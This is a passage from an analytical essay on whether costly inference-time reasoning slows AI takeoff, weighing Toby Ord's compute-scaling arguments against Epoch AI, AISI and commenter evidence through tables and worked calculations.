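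AlphaGo Zero gives some idea of how much network design can matter. Silver and colleagues trained several networks on the same games and combined each with the same search. Switching to a newer type of network added more than 600 Elo points, and merging two separate networks into one added about 600 more. Together, these gains equal over half of what search added to the final program. But human researchers found both improvements, and we can't infer from either whether a hundredfold gain is possible in language models.

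Even if one discovery made training a hundred times cheaper, it would produce only a single jump in progress. Ord estimates that the cost of training a GPT-4-level model falls about fourfold a year, through better algorithms and chips together. At that pace, a hundredfold saving takes about three years and four months, so the discovery would deliver that much progress at once. Progress would then continue at its old rate unless the new system found further improvements. For the discovery to cause a fast takeoff, it would have to be the first of several, or come when AI was already close to human level.

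Expensive reasoning could also make the jump larger by encouraging companies to build more chips and power plants, which would be available to run the efficient design when it arrived. One commenter proposed reducing this danger by making chips that run current designs very efficiently, so that new designs would have to run on slower, general-purpose chips. That might help, but companies would have to accept chips that could not make full use of their next discovery, and they seem to have little reason to agree.

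### AI companies as their own first customers

One commenter argued that if an AI company built a very clever system, the obvious first use for it would be the company's own work, building AI. The commenter expected people to fund and direct self-improvement at every stage, and did not expect them to stop for safety research just when progress had become easiest and most profitable. This is a good objection to the hope that a high price will give researchers time to study the first human-level system.

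The cost would not deter a large AI company. When AI in the illustrative fleet costs as much as human labour, the fleet can do the work of 24,000 people for about $3.5 billion a year, which would be an enormous research staff for one company.

Gwern went further and argued that a developer whose model costs a thousand times more to deploy has a reason not to deploy it. The developer can instead use the compute for training and distil the results, until a better model costs only a hundred times more to run, then ten times, and eventually no more than before. The public might never see the models in between. Ord likewise warns that outsiders would know less about the best systems, politicians would have less time to prepare, and the eventual release would be a more abrupt shock. In this scenario, the initial impact on the economy is still small, as in the argument for slower takeoff, but people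 outside the company get very little warning.

A company cannot wait forever to release its model, because customers' money pays for many of its chips and a competitor may release a similar model first. Having many AI researchers may also help less than expected. If their work cost as much as human labour, each chain would take about six weeks to do a day's work, and the research would still have to wait for people and experiments.

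Another commenter accepted that the first general AI would probably be short of compute, but still expected recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make better AI systems, to take months rather than years, and called this a sharp takeoff. An eight-month takeoff would also count as slow in the LessWrong author's sense, so the two disagree about whether takeoff could last several years. It could last that long only if the high cost of reasoning held back research inside the AI companies as well as sales to everyone else.

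## The case that progress slows before takeoff begins

The arguments so far are about what happens once AI reaches human level. In October 2025, Ord made a separate argument about how long it will take to get there. Developers can turn more compute into more ability through pre-training, reinforcement learning or longer reasoning. Ord thinks that pre-training has stalled and that reinforcement learning gives poor returns. That leaves longer reasoning, which takes extra compute every time the model is used. He therefore expects extra compute to do less for AI progress than it used to, and timelines to be longer than many people thought.

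Long reasoning can bring human-level AI sooner, as argued earlier, and progress can still slow down once the easy gains are gone.

However, a later start doesn't imply a slower takeoff. If companies keep building data centres while AI falls short of human level, the first human-level system will have more chips to run on, and its initial impact could be larger. Ord's argument implies a slower takeoff only if extra compute continues to add little ability beyond human level and AI systems doing research can't find better ways to use that compute.

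### Did pre-training stall, or did developers find something cheaper?

Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pre-training compute than the last. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, broke the pattern. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), it probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which was released about five months earlier. Most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4.

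So Ord's description of that period is accurate. But pre-training might have stalled because it stopped working or because developers had found a better use for their money, and the two explanations have different implications for the future. Epoch AI favours the second. Until September 2024, developers typically used 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. With the new reasoning methods, tripling the post-training budget helped at least as much as tripling the pre-training budget. As a rough illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training.

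OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But experiments on large models are slow and expensive, the company needed more post-training data, and its competitors were catching up or already ahead. According to this account, it did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model and released the result.

If this is right, growth in training compute should resume once post-training is no longer a small part of the budget. Epoch AI expected growth to resume soon but perhaps not to last, since developers may run short of good text for pre-training and good tasks for reinforcement learning. Ord's first premise is therefore much stronger as a description of 2024 and 2025 than as a forecast.

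### How Ord splits the gains of Claude Sonnet 3.7

A reasoning model can beat the model it was built on because training made it better at answering in the same number of tokens, or because it now writes many more tokens. Only the second gain requires extra compute each time someone uses the model.

To separate them, Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* compares two Anthropic models, the October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7. It plots benchmark scores against the average number of tokens in an answer, with tokens on a logarithmic axis. Users can set how long Sonnet 3.7 reasons, so it appears at several points, which lie close to a straight line. Sonnet 3.5 is a single point slightly below that line.

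Write S₀ for the older model's score, T₀ for the number of tokens it used, T₁ for the number the newer model used at its longest setting, and L(T) for the height of the newer model's line at T tokens. The total gain is then

L(T₁) − S₀ = [L(T₀) − S₀] + [L(T₁) − L(T₀)]

The first bracket is the vertical gap between the older model and the line, which is the improvement at the same answer length. The second is the further gain from moving along the line to longer answers. On three benchmarks, Ord found:

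| Benchmark | Gain at the same length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (high-school competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| A mock version of the AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The longest answers to the MATH problems had about thirty times as many tokens as the older model's answers. On GPQA Diamond, the increase was more than tenfold.

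The mock AIME result is the least reliable because the older model scored close to zero, where a straight line cannot continue. An S-shaped curve would fit better there, but Ord says longer reasoning still accounts for much more of the gain with any such curve. He also has to assume that Anthropic built Sonnet 3.7 directly on Sonnet 3.5. If Anthropic made other improvements in between, some of the gain at equal reasoning length came from those, and reinforcement learning contributed even less than the table suggests. The larger weakness is that the comparison covers only one pair of models from one company, both from the very beginning of the reasoning era.

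Anson Ho and Arden Berg had already studied the same two models for Epoch AI in August 2025, and credited training with about half of the gain. They fitted a curve relating pre-training compute to benchmark scores, then used it to estimate how much pre-training the older model would have needed to match the newer one. Their central estimate was about ten times as much as it had, with a range of one to a hundred times. They then compared Sonnet 3.7 with "extended thinking" turned off and on, and found that training and extended thinking contributed about equally. If the total gain was equivalent to ten times as much pre-training, each was equivalent to about three times as much.

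Much of the disagreement comes from how they treat the model with extended thinking turned off. That model still wrote two to three times as many tokens as Sonnet 3.5, and Ho and Berg count the benefit of those tokens as a gain from training. On Ord's line for MATH, using 30 times as many tokens adds 28 points, so using twice as many adds about 5.7 points and three times as many adds about 9. Moving those points from reasoning to training raises training's share of the gain from 18% to between 34% and 44%, which is not far from half. Ord's method seems better for estimating what the model costs to use, since someone has to pay for the extra tokens whether or not Anthropic classes them as thinking.

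Neither split shows what would have happened without reinforcement learning. Sonnet 3.5 probably could not have gained 28 points by writing thirty times more, because it had not learned to use the extra length. A commenter on Ord's next essay objected on these grounds, arguing that the point of reinforcement learning is to raise the level at which extra reasoning stops helping, and that GPT-5 does far better than GPT-4 when both use a great deal of inference. The commenter asked whether Ord really expected xAI's Grok 4 without its reinforcement learning to match the finished model if it could think for a hundred times longer.

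Ord agreed that training makes longer reasoning useful, and said that most of training's benefit came from this. The 82% is therefore best understood as the share of the improvement that users must pay for again with every answer, not the share that would have occurred without the training.

### Why reinforcement learning might need a million times more compute

Ord bases his estimate for reinforcement learning on the other panel of OpenAI's o1 chart, where accuracy on the AIME rose from about 33% to 66% as compute for reinforcement learning increased a hundredfold. The same increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore added about 16.5 percentage points in training and 30 in inference.

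In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord rounds the training slope to half the inference slope, or 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute. Climbing 60 points, from 20% to 80%, then takes four tenfold increases, or 10,000 times more compute. This is how he reaches his main claim, that 10,000 times more compute for reinforcement learning typically gives the same gain as 100 times more for inference.

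The slope determines an exponent, so a small change in it greatly changes the compute required. If the slope is 16.5 points instead of 15, the same climb requires increasing compute by a factor of about 4,300.

Ord checks the figure against a chart from the launch of o3, which covers more training and shows accuracy on another version of the AIME rising from about 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude, or 15.5 points for each. He also compares successive models. If scaling reinforcement learning has half the slope of scaling tokens, ten times more reinforcement learning should improve accuracy about as much as three times more tokens. OpenAI used about ten times more reinforcement learning for o3 than for o1, and o1 needed roughly three times as many tokens to match o3. On two benchmarks, o3 likewise needed roughly three times as many tokens to match GPT-5. This is weaker support because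 OpenAI has not revealed how much reinforcement learning GPT-5 received, and Ord infers another tenfold increase partly because it would fit the pattern. Later models also differ in ways other than reinforcement learning.

Ord uses an estimate from earlier research that inference must increase about 1,000-fold to match a GPT-sized step, or 100 times more pre-training. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain, so it must increase by a factor of 1,000², or 1,000,000.

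If the returns are this bad, why did reinforcement learning help so much? Ord's answer is that developers started from almost nothing. Suppose that pre-training takes one unit of compute and reinforcement learning starts at 1% of that:

| Reinforcement learning, relative to pre-training | Total training compute | Increase over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
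| 100% | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000% | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 10,000% | 101 | 9.2 times |

Ord estimates that each row improves the model about as much as tripling the length of its answers. The first increase made training only 9% more expensive, whereas tripling the length of every answer would have tripled the cost of serving customers. The step from 100% to 1,000% makes training 5.5 times as expensive but improves the model no more than the first increase did.

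A chart xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company had already reached the 100% row. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind, and that they might manage one more tenfold increase before this kind of cheap progress ended. Another millionfold increase is out of the question for now. For Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 chips, it would mean replacing every chip with five data centres the size of the original.

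### How reliable is the slope?

Jean-Stanislas Denain accepts much of Ord's argument in his February 2026 reply for Epoch AI. He agrees that extra inference usually seems more efficient than extra reinforcement learning when a model can solve a task by thinking for longer. He also agrees that reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible largely by letting models use longer outputs. He suspects that Ord understates the returns to inference, since Ord's estimates mostly ignore methods such as sampling many answers and choosing the best.

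Denain mainly doubts the figure of 10,000. The chart has an unlabelled axis and few data points, and he notes that details outsiders can't see often change how well training scales. He points to research in which one method of reinforcement learning had more than twice the slope of another on comparable benchmarks. The researchers used far less compute than OpenAI did for o1 and o3, so the result may not hold at OpenAI's scale. But if OpenAI doubled its slope, the climb from 20% to 80% would take 100 times more compute instead of 10,000, and a GPT-sized step would take 1,000 times more instead of a million.

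Poor early slopes would not be surprising. As Denain notes, OpenAI had little reason to use reinforcement learning efficiently when it was such a small part of training costs. He thinks developers have probably improved reinforcement learning considerably since then, mainly with better and more varied training tasks.

Another commenter on Ord's essay questioned his explanation for the shallow slope. Ord had connected it to how little a model learns from each attempt. In pre-training, a model learns something from every token of text, but in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and then get feedback only on whether its final answer was right. The commenter pointed out that if this made training less efficient by a constant factor, the line would move to the right without getting flatter. The line flattens only if the inefficiency grows as training goes on.

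The compute needed for each training step may well grow, because the model's attempts get longer. While DeepSeek trained R1, the average length of an attempt rose from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 steps, or roughly one token a step. If the compute per step is proportional to the length of the attempts, total compute grows roughly as the square of the number of steps, so 100 times more compute allows only ten times more steps. If ability also rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, a given multiple of compute raises ability half as much as it would if attempts stayed the same length. Ord thought that this could account for a large part of what he had observed. Developers might reduce the effect by limiting how long attempts become.

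The commenter also expected developers to improve the data once compute for reinforcement learning was no longer almost free. Combining these points, the commenter guessed that reinforcement learning needs 1.5 to 2 times as many orders of magnitude as pre-training, compared with Ord's estimate of three times as many. A GPT-sized step would then take between 1,000 and 10,000 times more compute.

According to Epoch AI, the compute used for the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes about three years, a thousandfold increase a little over four, and a millionfold increase between eight and nine. If Denain or the commenter is right, relying on reinforcement learning alone would add roughly one to three years to each GPT-sized step. If Ord is right, each step would take almost three times as long. These figures leave out better algorithms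 and assume companies can keep paying for fivefold growth.

### Who would pay for a thousand times more reasoning?

If reinforcement learning and pre-training can't supply the next GPT-sized step, developers could try to get it by using 1,000 times more inference. Ord told the commenter who had asked about Grok 4 that he doubts customers would pay for that.

Many people pay about $20 a month for an AI subscription, which Ord rounds up to a dollar a day. With 1,000 times more inference for each question, the same use would cost around $1,000 a day. He thinks about $10 a day is the most ordinary consumers might pay in the near future, since that is $3,650 a year, more than they spend on their computer and phone. If AI became as important to them as a car, they might pay $30 a day.

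Consumers could thus pay for roughly a tenfold increase in the inference used for each answer. After that, Ord expects inference per answer to grow only as fast as efficiency improves, which he puts at half an order of magnitude a year. A thousandfold increase would then take about four years, with the first factor of ten coming from higher prices and the remaining hundred from efficiency. By comparison, about three years passed between GPT-3 and GPT-4. AI progress would slow noticeably but still be fast by the standards of most technologies.

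Ord also worries about how more compute will be funded. More users and heavier use could pay for larger training runs, but not for longer reasoning. He thinks scaling could therefore stop paying for itself, and that investors would then stop funding more compute.

The commenter saw little difficulty in charging more, reasoning that if extra training and longer reasoning let a model complete longer and more complex tasks, people will pay more because those tasks are worth more. The commenter also recalled a 2022 analysis that led to the conclusion that AI would become more expensive to run but still cost less than hiring a person. Ord accepted that some industrial customers, such as those using AI to write software, might pay 100 or 1,000 times more per query, but he remained sceptical.

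Ord and the commenter seem to have had different products in mind. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes is unlikely to pay ten times more for slightly better ones. A company that gives an AI system a week of an engineer's work might pay up to the engineer's weekly wage, which is thousands of times more than consumers now pay for a single answer. Ord's limit is convincing for consumer subscriptions, but for paid work the system's hourly cost should be compared with a person's wages, and longer tasks can support much higher prices. The commenter's view therefore looks stronger for paid work, which matters most for takeoff, though it depends on models being reliable enough for companies to trust them with a week's work.

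The two disagreed less about progress itself than this exchange suggests. The commenter expected the next thousandfold increase in reinforcement learning to bring at least as much benefit as the last one. Ord said he expected progress to slow, but that his main claim was only that growth in compute would contribute less to progress.

### Has progress slowed since October 2025?

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single scale, on which Claude Sonnet 3.5 scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI first found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, though its data from before 2023 are very uncertain. In a newer analysis with data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fits separate lines to the record-setting reasoning and non-reasoning models. The reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024,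 while the non-reasoning models that came before or alongside the first of them gained 6.

GPT-5 came out two months before Ord's essay and is the latest OpenAI model he discusses, so it makes a convenient dividing point:

| Period | First and last record-setting models | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to February 2025, non-reasoning | GPT-4 (126.2) to GPT-4.5 (137.6) | 5.8 |
| September 2024 to August 2025, reasoning | o1-mini (136.6) to GPT-5 (150.0) | 14.8 |
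| August 2025 to June 2026, reasoning | GPT-5 (150.0) to Claude Fable 5 (162.5) | 14.9 |

By this measure, progress did not slow down. The scores are uncertain by about three points in either direction, so the last rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 19, but even 11 is almost twice the earlier rate.

One 2025 estimate had post-training compute growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, the leading developers should have run out of cheap increases in compute by early 2026, and some slowdown should have been visible by the middle of the year. Larger clusters or better training methods may have delayed it, but either would mean that Ord's constraint was weaker than it looked.

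However, the index doesn't separate progress by the kind of compute that produced it. It records how well a model did, regardless of how much compute the model used to answer. The line would look the same if developers had gained all 12.5 points after GPT-5 by making models think for longer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) acknowledges that inference scaling, heavier reinforcement learning and reasoning tokens all arrived within a few months of one another, so the trend does not show which of them caused the acceleration.

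Five of the thirteen record-setting reasoning models are OpenAI's "Pro" versions, which use extra compute for each answer. GPT-5 Pro scores only 0.3 points higher than GPT-5, but GPT-5.5 Pro scores 3 points higher than GPT-5.5. One would expect a widening gap if inference were becoming more important, though both differences are within the margin of error. The standard versions gained 8.7 points in the eight and a half months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, or about 12 a year, so Pro settings explain only a small part of the trend. However, the standard versions may also have been reasoning for longer than their predecessors.

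GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI's version for quick replies, fits Ord's account better. In May 2026 it scored 143.6, 15 points below GPT-5.5 and only 6 above GPT-4.5, the last non-reasoning model to set a record. That is a gain of about 5 points a year, close to the old rate. OpenAI may have made Instant a smaller model to keep it fast and cheap, in which case the comparison exaggerates what reasoning adds.

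The acceleration may also be narrower than the index suggests. Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, and those three rely heavily on mathematics and programming, the fields best suited to reinforcement learning. Progress on the fourth, WeirdML, followed a single straight line. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code for unusual machine-learning problems without outside tools, and developers may not have trained models for such conditions. However, WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration could have gone unnoticed.

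A test that holds the length of reasoning fixed would get closer to Ord's question, and tests without any chain of thought go further. In those tests, Redwood Research estimated a doubling time of 373 days (95% confidence interval 167 to 691), based on 14 models from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026. When Redwood Research measured task difficulty by the number of tokens o3-mini needed instead of by human time, the doubling time was 437 days, with a narrower interval of 341 to 571.

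Ord suggested that developers may have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence rather than more thinking time, though he later said this sounded stronger than he intended. If models had gained only thinking time, their performance without a chain of thought would have stayed flat, but it clearly improved over the whole period. Still, a trend fitted to seven years of models could easily hide a slowdown in the last two, especially with such a wide interval.

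The trend doesn't show that compute caused the improvement, since better data and algorithms would also help models perform better without a chain of thought. Denain doubts that reinforcement learning is driving the trend and notes that the trend may require larger models. If so, developers can sustain it only by resuming the growth in pre-training that Ord thinks has stalled.

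## How much training compute can longer reasoning replace?

Longer reasoning makes progress smoother only if it can replace training compute. The LessWrong author who first linked o1 to a slower takeoff thought it could replace it completely. The author wrote that researchers could learn what a GPT-5 trained with 100 times GPT-4's compute would be capable of just by testing GPT-4 with 100 times the inference compute.

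This assumes an exchange rate of one, meaning that one order of magnitude of inference compute replaces one order of magnitude of training compute. If the exchange rate is r, matching a model with T times the training compute takes T^(1/r) times the inference. The result depends heavily on r:

| Exchange rate | Inference needed to match 10 times the training | Inference needed to match 100 times the training | Training that 100 times the inference can match |
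|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times | 100 times |
| 0.85 | 15 times | 225 times | 50 times |
| 0.7 | 27 times | 720 times | 25 times |
| 0.5 | 100 times | 10,000 times | 10 times |

Ord's Forethought essay on governance puts the rate between 0.5 and 1 and uses 0.7 as a rule of thumb. At 0.7, the proposed test of GPT-4 would preview a model with only 25 times GPT-4's training compute.

A developer could easily run a test with more inference. By Ord's figures, GPT-4 took 10²⁵ units of compute to pre-train and uses 10¹⁵ to answer a question. Asking it 1,000 questions with 10,000 times the usual inference would take 10²² units, a thousandth of the pre-training compute. It is less clear whether the model could make good use of that much reasoning.

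### Early measurements from games and programming

Ord's range comes from two studies that predate reasoning models. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 small neural networks to play Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones used AlphaZero, which combines a network with search much as AlphaGo Zero does, and saved copies of the networks at 2,800 points during training. The copies varied widely in training compute, and Jones tested some of them with searches of 1 to 512 positions per move.

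With ten times more training compute, a player needed only about a fifteenth of the search compute to play equally well. Fifteen is 1.18 orders of magnitude, so each order of magnitude of search compute replaced about 0.85 orders of magnitude of training compute. Jones had not expected the two to be so easy to swap, and suggests it is because search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play across all of them. But each player's rating followed an S-curve as its search grew, so more search eventually stopped helping.

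*Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), a report for Epoch AI, extended the Hex experiment and found that the rate at which search replaced training depended on how well the players played. Among weaker players, it took slightly more than 1.6 orders of magnitude of search to replace one order of training, a rate of about 0.6. Among stronger players, it took 1.1 orders of search to replace 1.6 orders of training, a rate of about 1.5. Near perfect play, the tradeoff disappeared because players needed plenty of both.

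They also studied other methods, including having a model write many programs and keeping the best. Their overall estimates for language models, with the exchange rates they imply, were:

| Type of task | Extra inference | Training saved | Implied exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 1–2 orders of magnitude | about 1 | 0.5–1 |
| Tasks that involve step-by-step reasoning or split into easier parts | 2–3 | about 2 | 0.7–1 |
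| Tasks with cheap checking and cheap failures | 5–6 | 3–4 | 0.5–0.8 |

In these estimates, a developer can replace more training compute in total when answers are easy to check, but a given increase in inference compute doesn't replace any more than it otherwise would. The total matters more than the rate for previewing a much larger model. Villalobos and Atkinson had little confidence in the last row, though, because they had extended a curve for programming problems to twice the range of the data, and results on an easier mathematics benchmark had levelled off.

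They gave no figure for chain of thought. In 2023 there was little data on how its benefits grew with length, and users could mostly only turn it on or off. The 0.7 rule is therefore based on game search and repeated sampling, and provides little direct evidence about models that have learned to reason at length.

### A newer estimate for language models

Ruiloba Portilla (2026) made a more recent estimate in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a fellowship project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. The project grouped models by training compute and by the number of tokens they used on a benchmark, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, the set of PhD-level science questions, one group needed 1.6 million tokens, while a group with ten times the training compute needed 111,300.

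The ratio is 14.4, so this difference is 1.16 orders of magnitude, not the 1.4 that the project reports. That makes the exchange rate about 0.86 rather than 0.71, and matching 100 times the training would take about 200 times the tokens rather than 630. On a test of reasoning about long documents, the less-trained group needed about ten times as many tokens, a rate of one.

These figures give some support to the preview claim, but they compare groups of different models, which also differ in data, post-training and release date. A small model trained on a larger model's output, like the ones DeepSeek trained on R1's reasoning, benefits from the larger model's training compute, which isn't counted in its own total. Leaving that compute out would make inference look like a better substitute for training than it is.

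Two models that OpenAI released on the same day allow a cleaner comparison. OpenAI used nine times as much compute to train gpt-oss-120b as gpt-oss-20b, and users can set both to low, medium or high reasoning effort. Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger model scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much per extra token, but on tau2-bench, which tests customer-service tasks, the smaller model gained more. In general, the larger model gained more per token on the harder benchmarks.

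On SciCode, the smaller model falls further behind the larger one as both reason for longer, so no fixed exchange rate between reasoning compute and training compute fits a pair like this. If this is typical of hard tasks, previews based on longer reasoning will be least accurate for the new abilities that people most want to know about in advance.

### Why more reasoning stops helping

One reader of the original LessWrong argument objected that no amount of inference compute could make GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, solve AIME problems. The author replied that OpenAI had never trained GPT-2 to use a chain of thought, and that many people expected a model of its size to reach GPT-4's level with such training. The author cited o1-mini, which was probably much smaller than GPT-4 but far better at reasoning.

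The reader answered that such a model would have little in common with GPT-2 except its size, and would probably need much more training compute. They put the chance of reaching GPT-4's performance by fine-tuning GPT-2 with less than half of its original training compute below 5%. The reader has the better argument, because a small model with a lot of extra training is evidence of what training can do for small models, whereas the preview claim is about using an existing model for longer.

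Generating more answers is less useful without a reliable way to pick the right one. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses from GPT-2 would have a 63% chance of including the right one, but nobody could tell which it was without a way to check them. Villalobos and Atkinson describe a milder version of this problem with AlphaCode, a programming model from DeepMind. The share of problems it solved kept rising as it wrote more programs if every program could count as an attempt, but levelled off if it could submit only ten per problem, because its filter did not always pick the best ones.

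Long reasoning also has costs of its own, since a model can make a mistake at any step. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, treat reasoning as a series of choices. Suppose a model has to find the right answer among N possibilities. If it does so in n steps, with m options at each step, then N = mⁿ and the upper bound on its error is proportional to

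n × m^(2/d) × D^(−1/d)

where D is the number of training examples and d is the number of dimensions needed to describe the input. Take d = 4 and N = 10,000 as an illustration, and ignore D for the moment. Choosing the answer in one step gives an error bound of 100 units. Two steps with 100 options each give 20, and four steps with ten options each give 12.6. With eight steps, the bound rises again to 14.2, because the extra opportunities for error outweigh the benefit of easier choices.

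More training examples lower the whole curve, including its lowest point, which longer reasoning cannot lower. The calculation is simple and leaves out a reasoning model's ability to notice and correct its own mistakes, but it explains how reasoning can be extremely useful without replacing training beyond some point.

Other plateaus come from how researchers run a test. A model may hit a time limit, run out of room for its earlier work, or have only one chance to submit an answer. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to remove these obstacles. They gave models between 5 million and 100 million tokens per attempt, depending on the benchmark. In their main experiment, the models summarised their earlier work when it grew too long and could submit up to 999 answers.

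Several apparent limits then moved or disappeared. Performance kept improving well past the usual token budgets on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems), Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge in many fields) and TerminalBench (command-line work). According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, about 8% of its shorter cybersecurity tasks could be solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. In separate AISI tests on two simulated computer networks, performance rose steadily with the logarithm of inference compute, with no plateau up to 100 million tokens. But on HealthBench, which grades answers to medical questions, every model levelled off within its usual budget.

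These results also bear on the commenter's doubt that someone who had failed at a problem for twenty years would solve it in forty. At the commenter's rate of one token a second for eight hours a day, twenty years is about 210 million tokens. AISI cites an Epoch AI test in which a model had to rebuild existing software from scratch, a task that would have taken a human engineer weeks. A recent model used up to a billion tokens and made progress that earlier models could not. So at least some models on some tasks benefit from far more reasoning than the analogy suggests, although token counts can include text that a model rereads as well as text it writes.

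The commenter had allowed for part of this, arguing that a problem people can break into simpler ones was not so difficult after all. Rebuilding software fits that description, since a programmer can write and test one part at a time. The LessWrong author replied that human experience says little about very long reasoning, because two hours of thought and a whole career differ by less than three orders of magnitude. The difference is actually 4.6 orders of magnitude, since a 40-year career at 2,000 hours a year is 80,000 hours. People therefore have more experience with long efforts than the author allowed, although few spend an entire career on one problem.

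### One long chain or many short ones

Whether extra tokens help also depends on how a developer uses them. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one correct answer, which is useful if a computer can recognise it. But repeating short attempts won't help if they have no chance of success.

*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two separate paths, each made of 100 links, with all the links listed in random order. Given one end of one path, the model must pick which of two other endpoints is on the same path. Suppose, as a simplification, that each reasoning step finds the neighbours of one point. A chain of 99 steps can then always find the answer by following the path. A chain of 49 steps is right exactly half the time, and a vote among a million such chains does no better.

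Their harder example is a series of junctions, with a short route and a long route from each junction to the next. A chain that is too short to explore properly succeeds only if most of its choices happen to be good. The number of short chains needed therefore grows exponentially with the number of junctions, while the length needed for a single chain to succeed grows only linearly. Mirtaheri and colleagues tested this with small models they had trained and with a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. In both cases, there was a range of lengths in which shortening the chains slightly greatly increased the number needed.

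Real tasks are rarely this neat, but many have the same structure. A programmer often can't choose the next change until they have run the last one. When McFadyen and colleagues compared ways to divide a fixed number of tokens, parallel attempts worked best on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, where the model answers without using tools, and worst on tasks where the model had to act in a computer environment and build on the results.

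Estimates based on repeated sampling may therefore understate how much training compute a long chain can replace. But the long chain takes more time, and running more copies does not shorten it.

### Open problems with checkable proofs

Tasks with checkable answers gain the most from extra inference, because a model can try many approaches and stop as soon as one works. It can also use failed checks to decide what to try next. One example is writing mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step.

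Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026) presented a benchmark of 68 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or studied and that were still unsolved as of August. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose them for their interest and difficulty. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, solved two, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

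Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets and some changes to its tools. Across all attempts, it solved five problems:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the successes on the three additional problems cost more than $300, so the original limit would have cut them off. Total spending was over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. Most of the extra money went on failures, and Epoch AI counts 172 attempts on the remaining problems, all unsuccessful. Spending somewhat more helped Astra a lot on a few problems and not at all on most of the others, at least at these budgets, which is hard to summarise as a single exchange rate between reasoning and training compute.

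The results may understate Astra's mathematical ability. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) notes that a model might find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, especially if it has to rebuild known results that Lean's library lacks. An OpenAI model solved another Erdős problem with an 18-page proof, which took 1.2 million lines to write in Lean. Some of the $300 is therefore spent on translating arguments into Lean rather than finding them.

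The results also don't test the preview claim, because Epoch AI did not report giving the older models larger budgets. A direct test would give GPT-5.6 Sol a budget of $30,000 for each problem and check whether it solved the two that Astra solved for less than $300. Even then, nobody could calculate an exchange rate unless OpenAI disclosed how much compute it used to train each model.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in a single release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI that month. Some problems that Astra had failed to solve were therefore solved only weeks later. Anyone who had forecast progress from Astra's extra attempts would have expected it to be slower. It is hard to say whether a better model or longer reasoning made the difference without knowing how much compute OpenAI spent on each problem.

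### How far ahead a preview can see

AISI's work on cybersecurity tasks comes closer to testing this. AISI estimates each model's time horizon at an 80% success rate. When it raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, one recent model's time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours. On AISI's trend line for the best current models, the same increase raises the time horizon from about two hours to about 14 hours.

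So with 20 times the tokens, the weaker model could do longer tasks than the best models could at the smaller limit. AISI had earlier estimated that horizons at that limit double every 4.7 months, so the sixfold gain was worth about a year of progress. The weaker model's result with the extra tokens was a good preview of how the next models would perform in ordinary use, but it was far below the 14 hours those models could manage with 50 million tokens. AISI found that newer models generally gain more from extra tokens, so a preview like this will tend to underestimate a new model more at its highest token limit.

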